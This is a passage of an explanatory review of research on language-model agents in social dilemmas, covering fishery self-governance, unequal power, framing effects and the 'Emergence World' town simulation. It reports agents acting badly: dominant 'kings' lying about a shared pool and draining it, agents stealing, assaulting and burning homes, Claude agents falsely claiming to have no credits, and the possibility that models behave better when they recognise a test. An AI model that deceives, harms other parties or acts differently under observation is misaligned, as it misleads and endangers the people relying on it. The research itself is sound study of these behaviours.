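A milder rule lets agents talk to each other. Madmoun and Lahlou found that letting each agent send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a four-player stag hunt. In that game, cooperating is already the best choice for any agent that expects the others to cooperate, so the agents only need to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also have to resist the temptation to break their promises.

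### When agents write the laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery. After each month's fishing, the five agents could propose laws as short computer programs, for example to limit catches, fine overfishing, share savings or expel a member. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the law took effect and stayed in force.

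Each of the five agents needed 7 tons of fish a month, or 35 tons in total, and had to leave the game permanently if its catch and savings fell short. In the easiest setting, the lake could supply 50 tons a month. In the middle setting, the lake shrank until it could supply only 32.5 tons, though agents could save in the early months. In the harshest setting, supply dropped to 28 tons, exactly enough for four agents.

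The table shows how often a group reached the end of the year without anyone starving. Each figure comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

| Setting | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking supply | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in plenty, from 21 runs to 30, is encouraging but uncertain. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). There was no clear benefit in scarcity.

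In the harshest setting, the agents proposed laws that could have saved most of the group. Across all settings, 17% of their proposals would have expelled someone the preview named, but only 1.6% of those passed. Two changes each raised survival in the harshest setting to 27.5%. With extended reasoning, agents proposed and passed more expulsions, and all eleven successful groups got smaller. With a shared reserve of 100 tons at the start, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing fish. The survival measure counts both outcomes as successes because it records starvation but not expulsion.

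Rehm showed the models the same expulsion law many times, with or without a single note added to the prompt. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

These notes tell the agent what to value, so they work much like a persona instruction. They had little effect when fish were plentiful and removing a member would save nobody, so the agents apparently considered both the note and the situation. The large change in behaviour is therefore better evidence that the agents were following instructions than that they were sensitive to meaningless wording, although it also shows that a note can be enough to change whom an agent is willing to sacrifice.

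The timing of the removal also mattered. Agents approved a law 8% of the time when the preview showed that it would remove a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the same law would remove someone only in a later round. Most agents who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't missed it. When a note named the future victim, approval of the delayed law fell to 33%. Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. But a removal that may happen later differs in substance from an immediate one, and a sensible voter could prefer it.

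### When one agent has more power

Rules that work among equals may fail when one agent can ignore them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tested this with a shared pool of $120. After each of twelve rounds, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. In the version with equal rights, four agents can each take up to $30 a round. In other versions, three agents choose first, and the fourth sees what they took before choosing. This fourth agent is either a "boss", who may take up to $30, or a "king", who may take everything that remains. Some kings also tell the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

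Across eleven models, the pool survived in an average of 35% fewer runs with a boss, 73% fewer with a king and 87% fewer with a king who could lie than in groups of equals. GPT-5's groups preserved the pool in all five runs among equals and in none with a king. GPT-4o's groups preserved it in every run with an honest king, but in only three of five when the king could lie.

Greed alone doesn't explain why the kings emptied the pool. In each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. Suppose the other three players take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 points and the pool regrows in full, so it can earn 240 points over twelve rounds. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 points once and then nothing. A selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to empty the pool, which is roughly what the GPT-4o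 and o3 kings did in surviving runs.

The models playing the other kings apparently could have worked this out. When asked separately, all six models tested chose the more profitable long-run plan over an immediate grab at least 92% of the time. As with Llama-3-70B in the pasture, playing the game didn't reliably prompt the same reasoning.

The study also reports that pools failed sooner when the dominant agent took more (a correlation of −0.86). This is partly true by definition, because taking everything ends the game. The comparison with equal groups is more informative, because it shows that a model that shares well with equals, as GPT-5 did, may behave very differently once it can take everything.

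### What an agent learns from its environment

An agent rewarded for cooperating under one wording may learn to respond to that wording instead of learning to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues found this in a small model when they swapped the labels. Designers can't detect the problem from performance during training, because quite different lessons produce the same moves there. The table below compares three possible lessons in the prisoner's dilemma, where the training prompt always lists cooperation first.

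| Lesson learned | Training prompt, partner cooperated | Options swapped, partner cooperated | Training prompt, partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first option | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Raise the combined score | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Copy the partner's last move | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

To tell these lessons apart, designers need to test agents under conditions left out of training. New frames and layouts would show whether an agent's cooperation depends on how the game is described, which is a serious risk given that bullet points alone changed some models' cooperation by more than 75 points. New partners should include greedy ones and, ideally, ones trained to exploit the agent. The payoffs should sometimes make the usual cooperative action a mistake, as in the game that exposed the agent rewarded for the combined score. Tests with unequal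 power also seem worthwhile, since an agent in a group of equals has no chance to rule over the others.

The failures above suggest varying all of these things during training as well. No single label or layout would then be a good guide to the reward, so the agent should have to rely on something more general. But the experiments show only that a model can learn the wrong cue when the cue stays fixed. They don't establish that a model learns the right lesson when the cue varies, and the agent might only memorize a longer list of cues.

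Enforced contracts would make it harder to tell what an agent has learned. A selfish agent should cooperate when a contract heavily penalizes defection, so high cooperation under a contract is weak evidence of how the agent would act without a contract. This may not matter if the contract will also exist wherever the agent is used. If it won't, designers should test whether the agent still cooperates in games with no contract and no instruction to maximize points.

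## What would count as a disposition, and whether play in games shows one

A language model shouldn't have to cooperate equally often in every setting to count as having a disposition, since a person who shares with friends and bargains hard with strangers still has a character. In decades of experiments with these games, economists and psychologists have found that people react strongly to how a game is described, yet some people remain more cooperative than others over time. These results suggest that a fairer standard is whether some models remain more cooperative than others, even if framing changes how often each one cooperates.

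### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half were told it was the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game". People who knew the players had predicted how they would behave. The name changed cooperation far more than those people expected, from the first round onwards, and a player's reputation didn't help to tell cooperators from defectors.

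It seems too harsh to conclude from the strictest invariance test that these students and pilots had no disposition to cooperate, partly because a reputation is only other people's impression of a tendency. The American experiment also had just 48 players, so it could easily have missed a modest link between reputation and play.

A game's name might make players want to cooperate, or it might change what they expect from each other. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tried to separate these two effects. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one player controlled her own action, and also when the players moved in turn. If the name had made players want to cooperate, the difference should have remained in both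 cases. But a player who moves second already knows what the other has done, so the name can't change what she expects. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that such names affect people's beliefs about others, not their preferences.

Later work mostly agrees that beliefs matter but finds less consistent framing effects. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name than the Community name, the reverse of the usual result, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for their beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed effects of framing in public goods games, where both preferences and beliefs predicted how much people gave.

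### A tendency that lasts

The best-known evidence for a stable cooperative tendency comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014). *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) reports that 576 people in that study played a public goods game, a dictator game and both roles of a trust game. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to a passive partner. In a trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return.

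People who gave more in one of these games tended to give more in the others, while their willingness to punish varied separately. Peysakhovich and colleagues called this tendency to pay a cost to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype" and described it as stable over time. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* supports this, reporting that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

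The shared tendency might only reflect how people behave in laboratories, because these games have features in common, such as anonymous partners and unearned money. McAuliffe and colleagues tested this by having 276 people play repeated rounds of the dictator and trust games, and by asking the players and their acquaintances how altruistic and trustworthy the players were. The shared tendency correlated moderately with both sets of answers, so it seems to be more than a laboratory habit.

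Two hundred of the players returned at least a week later, and in their second session the link was not statistically significant. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games changes what they measure. The smaller second sample could also explain the result. But if experience does matter, the problem should be worse for language models, because their training text describes these games many times.

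### How both can be true

A small calculation shows how people can be sensitive to a name and still differ from each other in a stable way. Suppose a player in the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, values repaying a partner's cooperation at an extra *g* points. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth (3 + *g*)*q* on average and defecting 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. When *g* is greater than 1, the player does better by cooperating if

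*q* > 1 / (*g* − 1).

Now suppose the competitive name leads everyone to expect cooperation with a probability of 0.4, and the friendly name raises this to 0.6.

| Value of repaying cooperation (*g*) | Trust needed (*q*) | Competitive name | Friendly name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | above 0.2 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | above 0.5 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 1.5 | impossible, above 2 | Defects | Defects |

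Cooperation rises from one player in three to two in three, although nobody's *g* has changed. The players' ranking also stays the same, apart from ties. A stable ranking is therefore a better sign of a disposition than a constant cooperation rate, and it is roughly what the human studies measure when they correlate people's play in one game with their play in another.

A model that cooperates with a friend and defects against a rival may well have a disposition. "Cooperates with those who cooperate" is a disposition, and it predicts different behaviour towards different partners. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually repaid cooperation and seldom forgave a defection, so that disposition describes it better than any fixed rate of cooperation would.

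However, a disposition can't depend on just any condition, or we could describe any erratic behaviour as a disposition to do one thing here and another there. We can reasonably require that the condition could matter to someone deciding whether to cooperate, and that researchers name it before seeing the results. Unlike a partner's last move, the layout of a prompt doesn't qualify, so the reversals that Ye and colleagues found are hard to describe as a conditional disposition.

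The test that Ellingsen and colleagues used would also suit language models. If a model defects more when the game has a competitive name, even after seeing its partner cooperate, then the name affects its choice in some way other than by changing what it expects its partner to do.

### The same game with people and with models

A disposition should also respond to relevant changes in the situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with a partner who changed between rounds. Retaliation and gratitude are much less effective when partners keep changing, and people's cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% with changing partners.

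Most of the models didn't follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B dropped only from 93% to 88%, while Phi Mini MoE rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen's constant cooperation could reflect a strong cooperative disposition, but it could just as well mean that the model ignored what the prompt said about its partners.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. In the version with changing partners, each model played an opponent that had no memory, whereas the people played other people. The prompt also gave each model a persona, "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". The models are also small, and some are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

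### Whether a model recognises the game

A model's play in a famous game may reflect what it has read about the game. That reading could push it toward either defection or cooperation, since textbooks recommend defecting in a single round, while popular accounts of the repeated game praise reciprocity.

Gao and Raffo tried to keep models from recognizing the prisoner's dilemma by naming the two actions Blue and Yellow and never mentioning prisoners. They were following Chen and colleagues (2023), whom they cite as showing that models play less like textbook economists when a game's usual form is concealed. But their prompt still described "a repeated two-option game for points" and listed payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, which would be enough for anyone who knew the game to recognize it. They also didn't run a version with the real name, so they can't say whether hiding it made a difference.

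The dip in Grok 4.20's cooperation at the textbook penalties is equally indirect evidence. A more direct test would be to ask each model, after its last move, whether it knew the game, and then compare its play with how it plays an unfamiliar game that has the same incentives.

Recognising a test is a separate problem, and it affects people too. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) starts from a list of objections by Levitt and List, who noted that laboratory participants act under the experimenter's scrutiny. A model that infers from a payoff table that researchers are measuring its cooperativeness might also behave better than it would elsewhere.

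### Who has the disposition

With people, it is usually obvious whose disposition we mean. But a language model can play a selfish trader in one conversation and a generous neighbour in the next, so a disposition it shows might belong to the trained model, to the model together with its prompt, or to the character it is playing.

A set of trust games shows why the choice matters. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran these games with the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. The sender starts with 12 points and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12. The program triples the points sent, and the receiver returns as many as it likes. In a single round, a selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing.

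None of the chatbots played that way, even when told to be selfish. But telling them to be selfish or unselfish changed the amounts more than switching to another chatbot or another version of the game. Individuals therefore differed fairly little if each trained model counts as one, but a lot, mostly because of the prompts, if each combination of model and prompt does.

Ou and colleagues also found that the chatbots' reactions to their partners looked random. That result is weaker than it sounds, because each request had one chatbot play both sides of several games at once, which is not much like responding to someone else.

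Which individual to study depends on what one wants to know. A company choosing a model should care how it behaves across the prompts the company might write. Someone about to negotiate with the company's agent faces one model under one prompt, and it matters little to them that the same model would be generous under another. If the usual Assistant is itself a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, tests without a persona measure the Assistant, and their results may not apply once a prompt has replaced it.

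### From laboratory games to other conduct

Even a stable tendency in games would be of limited interest if it didn't extend to behaviour outside them. The evidence that it does so in people is weak. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had participants play seven games, including dictator, trust and public goods games. On another day, as the participants left the laboratory, each met a staged situation in which they could give money or help someone. Play in the games did not significantly explain either this behaviour or the participants' own reports of past good deeds. A later meta-analysis by the same researchers found an average correlation of 0.14 between play in laboratory games and behaviour outside the laboratory.

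Play in a game predicts behaviour outside it much better when the game resembles the real situation. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, compared four dictator games with donations to a charity collector whom participants met on campus a few days later.

| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations on campus |
|---|---|
| Share money with another student | 0.21 |
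| Share it with a charity | slightly lower |
| Share earned money with a charity | about 0.58 |
| Share earned money with a charity, face to face | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from having people earn the money first. The last game predicted donations well, but its correlation with interest in volunteering was only 0.03. Donating and volunteering were also almost uncorrelated with each other (0.02), so the inconsistency isn't just a fault of the games. By this measure, a model that conserves the fish but overgrazes the pasture is not so different from a person who donates but won't volunteer.

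*A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) gives a more encouraging example. Among fishermen who lived off a shared fishing ground, those who cooperated more in a laboratory public goods game exploited the fishing ground less, and so did those who were more patient. Patience and willingness to cooperate can both matter in the same commons.

McAuliffe and colleagues note a point from personality psychology: one act is weak evidence of how a person will generally behave, so researchers need to combine many acts from dissimilar situations. This helps explain the low correlations. Collecting that many acts costs much less with models than with people. A benchmark that combined games, negotiations and office tasks would test a model's disposition better than many more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

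### Five towns in 2026

The most widely reported attempt to study models outside short games is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which put ten agents into each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could talk, write, vote on laws and pay each other. They could also punch, steal and burn buildings, though the rules prohibited all three. Each agent's energy fell constantly and cost credits to recharge, and an agent died if its energy reached zero.

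| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Prohibited acts, share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's town had 183 crimes and died out within four days, and that Claude's had no crime. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, reported 683 crimes for Gemini. Grok's and Gemini's towns both had about 46 crimes a day, and Gemini's total was higher because its town lasted longer.

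Crime can't be the whole reason Grok's town died out, since all of Gemini's agents survived just as much of it. The GPT-5-mini agents died even though their town had hardly any violence. They cast no votes, used few of the available tools, and presumably failed to keep themselves supplied with energy. Survival in these towns depended partly on competence, much as it did at the lake.

The prompts also make the crime figures harder to interpret. Each agent had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to meet it, then added that violence was criminal. One role told its agent to manufacture conflict, including through "physical confrontations". According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, reporting a crime had no effect in the original towns, and nobody was punished. The models may have differed as much in how they interpreted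 these mixed signals as in their willingness to do harm. The prompt also told every agent that it was an AI agent in "an agent civilization" and which model powered it, so a model could have guessed that the town wasn't real and treated it as a video game.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers' logs don't support this for Grok, whose agents were punching each other within hours of the start and stealing about an hour later.

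Claude's town was also less virtuous than its crime count suggests. Its agents voted for proposals 98% of the time, although their instructions warned them not to vote for everything. In 18 confirmed cases, they falsely claimed to have no credits while begging for some. That was more than in any other town, though many of these cases were the same lie repeated to several neighbours. So even within one simulation, the model's restraint about violence didn't extend to honesty.

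### What changed in mixed company

In the mixed town, Grok's rate of prohibited acts fell from 4.6% to 0.4%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and base their boldest conclusion on it. They argue that safety should be judged for the whole system of agents and environment, because an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it.

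A conditional disposition would explain much of this without any drift. Claude's three prohibited acts in the mixed town all came from one agent, Kade. After another agent, Flora, burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade had not been provoked like this in the all-Claude town. A tendency to retaliate against severe harm could have been there all along, just as a tit-for-tat player looks like an unconditional cooperator until someone defects. Testing the system still makes sense, because a test of one agent among peaceful copies would have missed this tendency.

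The comparison for Grok has another weakness because Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed town, so part of the drop may come from the roles. Agents running on one model can differ widely. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora committed 114 prohibited acts and Mira 102, but Anchor committed only 3, even though Anchor had the role that called for physical confrontations. Akkil and colleagues say that the rates follow the model and not the role, but among these three agents they followed neither, and different memories and encounters may have mattered more.

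Three of the four models also appear in Affonso's ranking, which allows a rough check on whether games predict conduct in the towns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 71% of its decisions in the games, Gemini 3 Flash in 57% and GPT-5 Mini in 6%. The two more cooperative models kept all their agents alive while GPT-5 Mini lost all of its own, which fits the game results. But Gemini 3 Flash committed prohibited acts about 13 times as often as GPT-5 Mini, the opposite of what the games would suggest. With only three models, either pattern could easily be a coincidence. Researchers who repeat the comparison with more models should decide beforehand whether the games are supposed to predict survival, crime or honesty.
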